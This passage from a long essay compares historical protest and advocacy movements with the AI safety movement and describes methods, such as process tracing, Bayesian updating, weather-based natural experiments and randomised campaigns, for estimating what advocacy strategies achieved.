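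The essay estimates that protests raised the chance of Reagan's turn towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of Europe's pause on approving new genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 points. These are rough guesses, since its author spent only two to five hours on each case. The first version calculated the effect of protests by subtracting the chance that a policy would have happened without them from 100, which wrongly assumed that any policy that did happen had been certain to happen. If protests raise a policy's chance from 60 to 70 per cent and it then passes, they added 10 points, but this method would give 40.

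### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop alone, and she thought most Americans would support a freeze that applied to both countries. Campaigners started with town meetings and local ballots, and put their headquarters in St Louis to look mainstream. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and support averaged 72 per cent in 1983 polls, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

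The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Reagan won re-election easily and never negotiated a freeze. His government deployed the MX missile in 1986, which a freeze would have prevented. Yet in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing American and Soviet medium-range missiles, and his successor agreed to deep cuts in long-range ones.

Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the campaign, gives it much of the credit. The best evidence for his view comes from inside the government. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes an April 1982 memo in which Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating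 all nuclear weapons.

Reagan's public statements are weaker evidence. He told protesters in 1982 "I'm with you", but at about that time one of his aides was arguing for using the freeze campaign's language to win over its supporters. Other historians think Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons, and the treaties also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev. Wittner replies that Western peace campaigners had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him saying so, though a statesman has reasons to flatter campaigners. The campaign clearly worried the White House, but how much it contributed to the treaties is far less certain.

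Maar also explains why the freeze did not decide the 1984 election despite its popularity. Politicians campaigned on it, then backed weaker versions. In March 1983 Reagan announced a missile defence plan, known as "Star Wars", which gave frightened voters another reason to feel safe. A government could weaken support for an AI pause in much the same way, by announcing a huge safety research programme while letting the companies carry on.

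The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails in several places. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons and could settle the matter between them. Satellites could count missile silos, and warheads, unlike AI, were not tools people used at work. Everyone also knew what had happened at Hiroshima. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* also objects to the comparison, arguing that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

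### What *The Day After* did

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983, and at least 80 million Americans watched it. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* repeats the claim that the film depressed Reagan so much that it helped change his policy. Trippenbach and colleagues list the film among those that mobilised the public.

Studies of the film at the time found much less impressive effects. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed scores of studies. Viewers thought more about nuclear war for several weeks, but so did people who hadn't watched, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the film. Studies repeatedly found no change in which nuclear policies people favoured. Viewers did not flood Congress or the White House with letters, though some contacted antinuclear groups, mainly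 for information. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the evening broadcast. The one surprising change it found was a patriotic rally in public opinion that helped Reagan.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, more people intended to act against nuclear war, but they had less faith that their own actions would help. Fiske's earlier review had found essentially no effect on that faith, so the effect is unsettled. The question matters to anyone making frightening videos about AI, because Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in how often they thought about the issue and how much they believed they could affect it.

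About three quarters of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left the film little room to persuade them. Powell also notes that fear of nuclear war had peaked in 1982. Surveys cannot rule out an effect on President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* also quotes his next thought, that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. That thought is consistent with either an arms build-up or a treaty.

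### Insulate Britain and the climate movement

In autumn 2021 a small group called Insulate Britain blocked motorways to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and every home by 2030. National newspapers printed these demands. University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain* attributes this coverage to the novelty of the tactic, since Extinction Rebellion, a larger climate group, was getting less and less attention as it repeated its occupations of central London. But after three weeks, 72 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll opposed the roadblocks, according to InfluenceWatch, a site critical of such groups.

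Insulate Britain announced in February 2022 that it had failed, according to Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022). Labour made home insulation a core policy that April, and in November the Conservative government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* calls the scheme a clear policy change that the protests produced. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the roadblocks drew attention to insulation, which more moderate groups then used.

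But Russia invaded Ukraine in the same month that Insulate Britain gave up, and energy bills soared, which would have given any government a reason to spend money on insulation. Ireland, which had no such roadblocks, expanded its insulation grants that February as energy prices rose. The British scheme was also tiny compared with what the protesters had demanded, at roughly £35 for each home in the country. The protests may have made ministers more likely to choose insulation when they needed an energy policy, but we can't separate the effect of the protests from that of the bills by looking at the sequence of events.

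The case that Extinction Rebellion influenced policy is somewhat stronger. It occupied central London in April 2019, Parliament declared a climate emergency weeks later, and the government legislated for net zero emissions in June. *Efficacy of AI Activism* credits the group with bringing that pledge forward by one to three years. However, ministers had already asked their official climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, so it is more plausible that the protesters sped up the decision than that they prompted it.

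*The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, 2024) found that British climate protests aimed at industry got more news coverage than others, while protests aimed at the public got more favourable coverage. If AI protests follow the same pattern, blocking Anthropic's doors would get more coverage than a protest aimed at the public, but the coverage would be less favourable.

A government can buy insulation, and households end up with lower bills, whereas an AI pause would take something away from companies and their customers. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, adds that AI may change much faster than the climate, which would leave the AI safety movement less time to learn from its mistakes.

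### Promises about chickens

Campaigns for farm animals more closely resemble the AI safety movement's dealings with companies. Activists ask food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and often threaten bad publicity if they refuse. More than 1,000 of these pledges, about 40 per cent of the world total, were due to be met in 2025.

*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports the campaigners' own figure for pledges due by 2024. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that by February 2026 companies had kept only 64 per cent of all pledges due by the end of 2025. Since they had kept 93 per cent of those due by 2024, they must have kept well under 64 per cent of those due in 2025. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments with* also pointed out that counting every company equally overstates progress if the biggest egg buyers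 are falling behind.

Companies have been much worse at keeping a more demanding pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment. It sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space, slower-growing breeds and independent checks. Companies had kept 6 per cent of the pledges due by 2025, and 76 per cent of the companies concerned had published no progress. The commitment is newer than the cage-free pledge and more expensive to meet, so its complexity is only part of the explanation.

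Researchers can study these campaigns better than the freeze or the roadblocks because they can compare many companies and countries. Founders Pledge noticed in 2018 that companies often made cage-free promises just after a campaign had targeted them, and made none in periods without campaigns. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which found that every hundred new pledges were associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of hens kept cage-free, after allowing for legislation. Some of that rise may reflect shoppers who were starting to care about hens anyway, but this is still unusually good evidence that pressure on companies works.

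It works less well where keeping the promise is expensive. Cage-free housing costs American egg producers at least 8 to 19 per cent more, and supermarkets can pass much of that on to customers. An AI company that stopped training its best models would be giving up its main product. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is roughly what one would expect from the cage-free figures.

### British abolition

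Miller chose abolition because slavery, too, was "deeply embedded in the economy" and extremely costly to end. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more, as Transformer points out. That pace offers little reassurance to someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years.

The committee attacked the slave trade first because abolishing slavery itself seemed hopeless. Its supporters collected testimony from sailors and former slaves, petitioned Parliament from hundreds of towns and gave up West Indian sugar. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France soon made any reform look dangerous. Insiders made the breakthrough in 1806, when the lawyer James Stephen helped draft a bill that stopped British ships from supplying slaves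 to foreign colonies, and ministers presented it as a way to hurt the enemy. The law ended a large part of the trade, and the full ban passed the following year.

Historians still argue about why Britain abolished slavery. Eric Williams claimed in 1944 that Britain gave it up once the West Indian plantations were losing their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it, which makes the abolitionist campaign look more important. Enslaved people also rebelled, notably in Jamaica in 1831, which made slavery harder to defend and more expensive to maintain.

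Abolitionists could call witnesses to slavery, which AI safety advocates cannot do for a future catastrophe. Parliament also bought off the opposition by paying slave owners £20 million in compensation.

### AI ethics, the nearest neighbour

The AI ethics movement has faced the same technology and companies as the AI safety movement, in the same years. It developed in universities and civil rights groups, publishes at academic conferences and usually talks about people whom AI has already harmed. If norms and allies decide how much influence a movement has, this comparison should be the most useful one.

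The AI ethics and AI safety movements have recruited similar numbers of researchers. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 conference papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. More authors wrote only about safety (9,634) than only about ethics (7,264), but many appeared just once. Among people with at least two papers, the gap was narrower: 1,233 wrote only about safety, 1,003 only about ethics, and another 2,328 about both. A single keyword was enough to count a paper as mixed, so the last figure probably overstates how many people work in both fields.

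Nobody seems to have systematically compared press coverage of the AI safety and AI ethics movements. The safety movement's open letters got worldwide attention in 2023. AI ethics advocates can offer reporters somebody to interview, such as Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him.

The AI ethics movement won laws earlier than the safety movement, whose main laws, SB 53 and RAISE, came in 2025. San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and in 2021 New York City required employers to commission bias audits of hiring software. Concerns about discrimination also shaped much of the EU's AI Act. But the early laws were not always effective. When researchers checked 391 New York employers in 2024, only 18 had posted an audit.

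The ethics movement has also produced one of the best small tests of public pressure on AI companies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' systems for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. A year later Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those companies' systems, along with those of two companies the first study had not named. The three named companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. The other two companies' systems misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women. The companies were not chosen at random, but few episodes in either movement's history have a comparison group.

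Comparing the two movements as wholes is much harder, because each affects the other. They compete for the same reporters, grants and legislators. They have also won and lost together, as when Biden's executive order covered both sets of concerns and Trump revoked all of it. Suppose the safety movement's publicity in 2023 led to five extra laws on its own subjects and five on discrimination. Someone comparing the movements would see no difference and conclude that the publicity had achieved nothing. If the publicity had instead taken attention away from discrimination, the same comparison would exaggerate its success.

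The movements are even changing strategy at about the same time. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-executive director Amba Kak says that her organisation had concentrated on government policy but now thinks this will fail unless people build power from below. Many in the AI safety movement, which has very different norms, reached the same conclusion, presumably because both movements were reacting to the same companies and the same president.

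### The movements nobody studies

People remember abolition because it succeeded, but studying only successful movements can mislead. Suppose that 20 of 100 movements succeed, and that 60 of the 100 use a wide mix of tactics, which makes no difference to the result. A historian who studies only the successes will find that 12 of the 20 used a wide mix, and may well recommend it. She would have to study the failures to learn that 48 of those 80 also used one, which is the same 60% rate.

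The Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, are a useful check on lessons drawn from abolition. They campaigned in the same country a few years later and also relied on mass petitions. More than three million people signed the one they presented in 1842, and the Commons rejected it by 287 votes to 49. Most of their demands became law long after the movement had collapsed. In February 2003, millions of people marched against the invasion of Iraq, which began the next month.

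People can also overlook successes in hindsight. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* suggested that when protesters stop a technology early, people later assume it was doomed anyway, and the protest disappears from the record. The two errors bias conclusions in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A fairer method would select movements by how they looked at the start and study all of them, whatever their outcome.

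### Social Change Lab's case for a movement

Social Change Lab has done the most to apply this history to AI. Its report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a civil society response that is small, concentrated in rich countries and divided over whether to focus on present harms or extinction. It estimates that this response receives less than 0.1 per cent of what is spent globally on AI, and calls for more coordination and more money for public mobilisation.

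The lab has an interest in that conclusion, since it would have less work if it found that movements achieve little. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, which credits Insulate Britain with the £1 billion scheme. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab asked for $52,750 to study mobilisation and offered to advise AI campaigns. It does publish inconvenient results, including signs that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies.

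*Where is the AI safety movement?*, the lab's article in Waging Nonviolence, lists five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. The nuclear freeze movement arguably had all five in 1982 but never won a freeze. The article also says that activists used Williams's arrest to force cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the police arrested Williams. If an expert can get the order of such recent events wrong, accounts of why Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 deserve some caution.

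### Lessons that hold in more than one case

Rogers thinks the climate movement gained from having many groups with different tactics and one overall goal. Harris, in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, draws on five Sentience Institute case studies and likewise recommends that animal advocates use a wider range of tactics aimed at institutions. Abolitionists combined petitions and boycotts with clever legislative drafting, and American cage-free campaigners combined corporate pressure with undercover investigations, lawsuits and legislation. The lesson is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Big movements use more kinds of tactics simply because they have more people, and the Chartists used many kinds without winning their demands. The AI safety movement also lacks one overall goal, and Rogers wonders whether groups worried about AI could ever agree on one.

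The evidence for organising before a crisis is slightly better. European campaigners against genetically modified crops had been building groups since the 1980s, so they were ready when events in 1997 and 1998 brought the issue to public attention. Insulate Britain had made its demands well known before energy bills rose sharply. Neither case shows what would have happened without the preparation, though a group is unlikely to benefit from a crisis if it doesn't exist yet.

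The evidence is strongest for specific demands that outsiders can check. Companies kept far more of their promises about cages than about the five-part chicken standard, and the face-analysis companies fixed errors after researchers measured them and published the results with the companies' names. An AI safety group following these examples would ask each company for one thing, such as letting outside evaluators publish their findings in full before a release, and then report which companies had done it.

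## Estimating what a different strategy would have achieved

Suppose an AI safety group asks ten companies to let outside evaluators publish their findings, and six agree. The group will probably count all six as successes, but some of those companies may have planned to do so anyway because a law was coming or a rival had gone first. To know what the group achieved, you would have to know how many companies would have allowed publication if the group had done something else.

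The counterfactual effect of a strategy is its outcome minus the outcome another strategy would have produced. If six companies agree after a public campaign and four would have agreed after private meetings, the public campaign gained two companies. Researchers can count the six but have to estimate the four, because the companies faced the public campaign instead. The effect also depends on the alternative. If only one company would have agreed without any pressure, the same campaign gained five compared with doing nothing. People who disagree about whether a campaign "worked" are sometimes comparing it with different alternatives.

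### Why results alone mislead

Events in AI change people's minds while campaigners are trying to change them. In September 2026, company heads called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. A group that launched a campaign that month and then saw a favourable poll could not tell how much its campaign had contributed. AI incidents cause the same problem, and the August 2026 focus groups suggest that such incidents can be very persuasive.

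Groups also choose strategies to suit the circumstances. MIRI turned to the public after ChatGPT had made the public interested in AI, so anyone who compared MIRI's influence before and after the change would mistake some of ChatGPT's effect for an effect of MIRI's bluntness. The error can also make a strategy look less effective than it is, as when a super PAC has a lower win rate because it spends in difficult races.

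One group's work can show up in another group's results. If a blockade frightens a minister into meeting a moderate group, the moderates may record the meeting as their own success. Results can also take years. An evaluator who judged California's SB 1047 in October 2024, a month after the veto, would have called it a failure. A year later, after SB 53 was signed, the same effort looked like an early stage of passing that law.

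Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that advocacy is hard to evaluate. They compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform had spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed their law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions had made a similar effort, with help from large businesses and from Al Gore, whose climate film had won an Oscar, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might have been mainly luck.

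They also pointed out that opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. They concluded that judging advocacy is a craft that depends on knowing the politics and the people, and that evaluating a single project is almost impossible. Their two campaigns are good evidence that final results depend a lot on luck. But researchers can still measure smaller steps, such as whether a briefing makes a legislator more likely to sponsor a bill.

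### One more group or a different movement

Suppose a law has a 10 per cent chance of passing without any AI safety groups, a 40 per cent chance with ten groups and a 41 per cent chance with eleven. The movement has added 31 percentage points, but the eleventh group has added only one. A donor deciding whether to fund that group needs the one-point figure, but impact reports often encourage donors to think about the movement's total effect.

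You can't tell from either figure what would have happened if all eleven groups had campaigned in public instead of, say, eight of them working privately. People who argue about the movement's style are really asking this question, which is much harder to answer because no country has had an AI boom alongside a safety movement with completely different habits. PoliSciData's *When History Misleads* summarises work by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, who showed that when a "what if" question lies far outside anything researchers have observed, the answer depends mostly on the assumptions in their statistical model.

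Estimates of each group's effect also can't simply be added together. If a bill passes by one vote and three groups each persuaded one senator, the bill would have failed had any one of them not acted. Each group can truthfully say that it made the difference, and a donor who adds up their claims will count the same law three times. But if either of two groups could have won the vote alone, removing one changes nothing, so by the same test neither made a difference.

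A campaign can also bring forward a change that would have happened anyway. Suppose a testing law cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year (another invented figure). A campaign that wins 20 years of such a law, when it would not otherwise have passed, removes about 2 points of risk. If the law would have passed two years later anyway, the campaign removes only 0.2 points. People who expect the most dangerous systems to arrive within those two years will value the earlier date far more, because the later law would have come too late.

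### Judging a history that never happened

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that without an experiment there are only two ways to test what caused an event. Researchers can look for real cases in which the supposed cause was missing, as people do when they compare AI safety with the nuclear freeze or cage-free eggs. Or they can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed. Historians often use the second method without admitting it, since anyone who says a campaign caused a law implies that the law would have failed without it.

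An imagined history is only as good as the facts and general principles behind it. It also has to account for everything else that the imagined change would have affected, a requirement that Fearon, borrowing from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls "cotenability". Stephen Van Evera argued that the First World War would have been much less likely if Europe's leaders had not believed so strongly in the advantages of attacking first. Scott Sagan doubted that this belief could be removed without changing anything else. He replied that armies built only for defence could not have protected their countries' allies, which might have led to other wars.

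Fearon expects small changes to pass this test more easily than big ones, because leaders often consider several options and could plausibly have chosen another. For example, it is fairly easy to imagine the Future of Life Institute deciding not to publish its open letter in March 2023, but much harder to imagine the movement courting the public from 2005 onward. A mass movement would have attracted different people and donors. Perhaps nobody would have founded OpenAI, and then there might have been no ChatGPT in 2022 to worry the public. Anyone who claims that an early public campaign would have won a pause by now has to account for these other changes.

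Fearon also warns against calling every accident that was necessary for an outcome a cause of it. Pascal thought that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, but few people would list her nose among the causes of the First World War. One of Fearon's answers is that a cause should make the outcome noticeably more likely than the many other things that could have happened. Strategists need causes of that kind because they can't plan around accidents. If a minister took up AI risk after a chance conversation on a train, the conversation may have mattered enormously, but a group couldn't base a strategy on such meetings.

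### Process tracing and a worked example

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step would have left behind. If a campaign caused a law, somebody with power must have noticed the campaign, changed their plans because of it and persuaded others. Researchers can then look for emails, diary entries and changes between drafts. Some evidence can rule a claim out. If the sponsor finished writing the bill before the campaign began, the campaign did not inspire it. Other evidence is rare but very convincing, such as a private memo in which the sponsor says the campaign changed her mind. Most evidence only makes the claim somewhat more or less likely.

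Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher starts with a 20 per cent probability that a campaign caused a law, meaning that the law would not have passed without it. She then discovers that two clauses copy the campaign's own draft word for word. She thinks there was a 60 per cent chance of finding this if the campaign caused the law. If it didn't, she puts the chance at 15 per cent, because sponsors sometimes borrow wording for bills they would have introduced anyway. The new probability is:

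(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 0.50

The copied clauses raise the probability that the campaign caused the law from 20 to 50 per cent, because they are four times as likely if it did as if it did not. If she had searched and found no copied clauses, the probability would have fallen to about 11 per cent. If 95 per cent of successful campaigns claim credit for a law, but so do 85 per cent of campaigns that made no difference, a newsletter in which the campaign claims credit would raise the probability only from 20 to 22 per cent.

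Her starting point matters too. With the same copied clauses, someone who began at 5 per cent would end at 17, and someone who began at 50 would end at 80. If people write down their numbers, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the sponsor tells an interviewer that she used the campaign's draft, her statement adds very little to the evidence from the copied clauses.

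Process tracing could establish who put a specific rule into a policy, such as the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. It is much less useful for judging whether a different strategy would have achieved more, because there are no records of what an untried strategy would have done.

### The letters and the summit of 2023

In 2023 two open letters about AI risk came out about two months apart, and that November Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Many people in the movement see the summit as a result of the letters. The order of events makes this plausible, but many other things happened that spring that could also have led to the summit.

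| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The pause letter makes news, and Britain publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global summit |
| 24 April | Britain announces its £100 million taskforce |
| 20 May | Leaders of the G7 countries agree to start joint talks on AI |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
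| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The pause letter's main demand failed, since no major company stopped training. Frazier noted that a year later, OpenAI and Meta were reportedly about to release models they said would be able to reason and plan. But its signatories also asked developers to work with governments on stronger regulation (World Economic Forum, 2023), and there is some evidence that this request had influence.

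The best evidence is a call for a summit signed by twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act (European Parliament, 2023). They wrote that they had taken note of the pause letter, shared some of its concerns and agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", but they distanced themselves from "some of its more alarmist statements". One of them, Dragoş Tudorache, told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist". So they found the letter useful even though they rejected its tone.

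It is less clear whether the letter changed their plans. Earlier in the same text, they explain that widespread public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement had prompted them to reflect on their work. ChatGPT would have given them that reason without the letter. They were also already negotiating the AI Act, so they may well have wanted rules for general-purpose models anyway. The letter may have mattered mostly because it gave them something respectable to cite.

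The members asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a summit, but Rishi Sunak held the one at Bletchley, and no public record seems to show that the members' call influenced him. If it didn't, any influence the pause letter had on Downing Street must have come some other way, perhaps through the press or through Ian Hogarth's April essay, which made a similar argument.

The extinction statement may not have triggered the summit, even though Sunak announced the summit only eight days after the statement came out. A government would struggle to plan an international summit in eight days, and Time's *Ground zero for AI safety* reports that Sunak had already invited the three company heads when they met in May. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he also asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the meeting took place six days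 before the statement was published. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures first, or the two people may have mixed up events from a busy month.

If Sunak had already seen the statement, it could have influenced him, but its later publicity could not have led him to plan the summit. If the sources misremembered, the statement may have had nothing to do with that meeting, although the government's account confirms that existential threats came up. Either way, officials were discussing such threats before the statement became news.

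At Bletchley, Sunak said AI might "pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", according to the Daily Herald. This is almost the same comparison as in the statement. It is good evidence that the statement influenced how Sunak described the danger, but weak evidence that it caused the summit. By November the comparison was famous, and a prime minister hosting an AI safety summit might have used it regardless of why he decided to hold the summit.

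The summit's agenda also fits the view that the letters influenced what the summit covered more than whether it was held. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* says the British government deliberately limited the summit to the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, and that the event made long-term risks prominent. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, describes the invitation to world leaders as a big play by the prime minister, who had his own reasons for wanting Britain to lead on AI.

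### If the letters had never appeared

In a history with one small change, the organisers of both letters write drafts but cannot agree on the wording, so neither letter is published. OpenAI still releases ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same dates. Geoffrey Hinton would still have left Google in May to warn about AI, and Hogarth would still have written his essay. The G7 talks and the British taskforce would probably have gone ahead too, and governments would very likely have held some large international meeting on AI within a year or two.

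Without the letters, the summit would have been less likely to focus on catastrophic risk. A minister who talked about extinction before the letters would have been relying on a few individuals, but after the statement could point to the heads of the leading companies and many of the best-known scientists in the field. Without those names, the summit might have spent more time on jobs, disinformation and economic growth. The companies' promise to give governments early access to their models, which *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reports was short on detail, might have come later or not at all. But Sunak had reportedly secured a version of that promise in the May meeting, which is a reason to give private access some of the credit.

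It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the pause letter, because the letter may have shaped the extinction statement that followed. The statement came after two months of argument about the letter. It was a single sentence and contained no demands, so company heads who had not signed the letter could sign the statement. Without the letter, the statement's organisers might have written something longer that fewer people would accept.

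The letters combined insider and campaigning approaches. They were public, but the search data from Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that they raised little public interest in regulation, so any influence on governments probably came through officials and journalists. The statement also depended on signatures from people whom members of the movement had known privately for years. Estimating what would have happened without the letters therefore does not show what would have happened if the movement had spent 2023 organising voters.

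British government papers could settle some of this. A summit proposal dated before 29 March would rule out both letters as its origin, while a memo citing either letter would be strong evidence that the letter led to the summit. Britain normally opens such papers after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until 2043 unless former officials publish their own accounts.

### Rain on protest days

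Sometimes chance decides which places get the full effect of a campaign, and researchers can treat this as a natural experiment. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009. They compared counties that were about equally likely to have rain in April, some of which happened to be wet on the day. Rain keeps people at home whatever the local politics. Comparing places with large and small rallies would have been misleading, because conservative places hold bigger rallies and also elect more Republicans.

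In the 2010 House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was about one percentage point lower in the wet counties. By these estimates, for every 10,000 residents, rain kept about 8 protesters at home and lost the Republicans about 104 votes. Dividing the lost votes by the missing protesters gives a little more than 12 votes per protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21.

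In 2009, the representatives of wet districts also voted 2 to 3 points less conservatively on a 100-point scale, on which the two parties were about 85 points apart. This difference did not shrink in 2010. If the rallies had influenced politicians only by revealing what voters thought, it should have shrunk as politicians learned this from other sources. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by bringing together people who then organised locally.

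The method assumes that rain on 15 April affected later votes only by changing the number of protesters. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 ways weather-based research might violate this kind of assumption. According to PoliSciData, plausible violations are often large enough to overturn published results. Madestam and colleagues checked rain on other days between 1980 and 2008 and found no effect as large as that of rain on the day of the rallies. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but they acknowledge that rain could still have reduced press coverage of a rally without changing its size.

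AI protests are too small and too few for this method. Even if each protester had added 12 votes, the 300 people at the peak of the London march would have added about 3,600 in a city of roughly nine million people. If AI safety groups ever hold rallies in several hundred towns on one day, researchers could use differences in weather between the towns to test whether bigger crowds lead to more members, donations and support from legislators.

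For now, competing news may be a more useful source of chance variation than the weather. In 2007, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed that the United States was less likely to send relief after a foreign disaster if the Olympic Games were crowding it out of the news. Some AI campaigns also happen to launch on the day of an earthquake or a resignation. With enough launches, researchers could compare these campaigns with the rest and estimate how much difference press coverage makes.

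### Experiments that campaigners could run

Campaigners can randomise some of their own work. In the summer of 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results from their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Since chance decided who got them, neither the news nor the legislators' existing opinions can easily explain the difference.

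Legislators talk to each other, so the half who received nothing may have heard about the results anyway. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data to allow for this and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) then published a correction for a coding error, so it would be unwise to rely on that estimate. Such spillovers could still affect any experiment in a small legislature.

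An AI safety group could poll every congressional district about one bill, such as a requirement for independent audits, and send the results to half of the House. With 435 members, the experiment could reliably detect a rise in sponsorship from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. Such a rise would suggest that legislators hold back because they misjudge their voters. If nothing changed, legislators may already know what voters think and also know that few will base their vote on it, in which case campaigners should try to make the issue matter more to voters. The experiment would test only the effect of information, not what a private meeting or a crowd outside the office would add.

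Groups can also stagger their campaigns. They lose little by doing this, because few have enough staff to start everywhere at once. Suppose a group plans to organise in 60 districts and randomly picks 20 to start in January, 20 in May and 20 in September. By May, the share of voters who name AI as a top issue has risen from 4 to 9 per cent in the first 20 districts and from 4 to 7 per cent in the other 40 (invented numbers). The campaign's effect is about 2 points rather than 5, because an event such as an AI incident in March would also have affected the 40 districts where the campaign had not started.

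A staggered campaign has to reach places in random order. Humans in Control works mainly in early primary states, where candidates and reporters gather anyway, so comparing those states with the rest of the country would be misleading. It could instead choose at random which counties within each state go first. It could also compare two strategies directly by having volunteers start by talking about extinction in some counties and about jobs in others. Staggering doesn't work for a march on Washington or anything else that reaches the whole country at once. If news of a local campaign spreads to places still waiting for it, the measured effect will be too small.

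Forecasts suit a community that already likes to state probabilities. Before making a grant, a funder could ask forecasters how likely a law is to pass with the grant and without it. If they say 30 and 22 per cent, they estimate that the grant raises the chance by 8 percentage points. Recording these forecasts makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that the law was bound to pass, or that it could not have passed without them.

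We will only ever be able to test one of those two forecasts. The 30 per cent may also overstate the grant's effect, because forecasters might assume that a funder who pays for a campaign knows of a friendly senator. A funder could remove that clue by choosing at random among campaigns it likes equally. But confirming an 8-point effect on the chance of a law passing would take more than 900 campaigns, far more than the movement is ever likely to run. Forecasts are more useful for finding out who makes good predictions and for seeing when expectations change. If somebody had published daily forecasts of an AI summit in 2023, we would know whether the odds rose after GPT-4, after the pause letter or only after Sunak's announcement.

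### How funders and groups judge themselves

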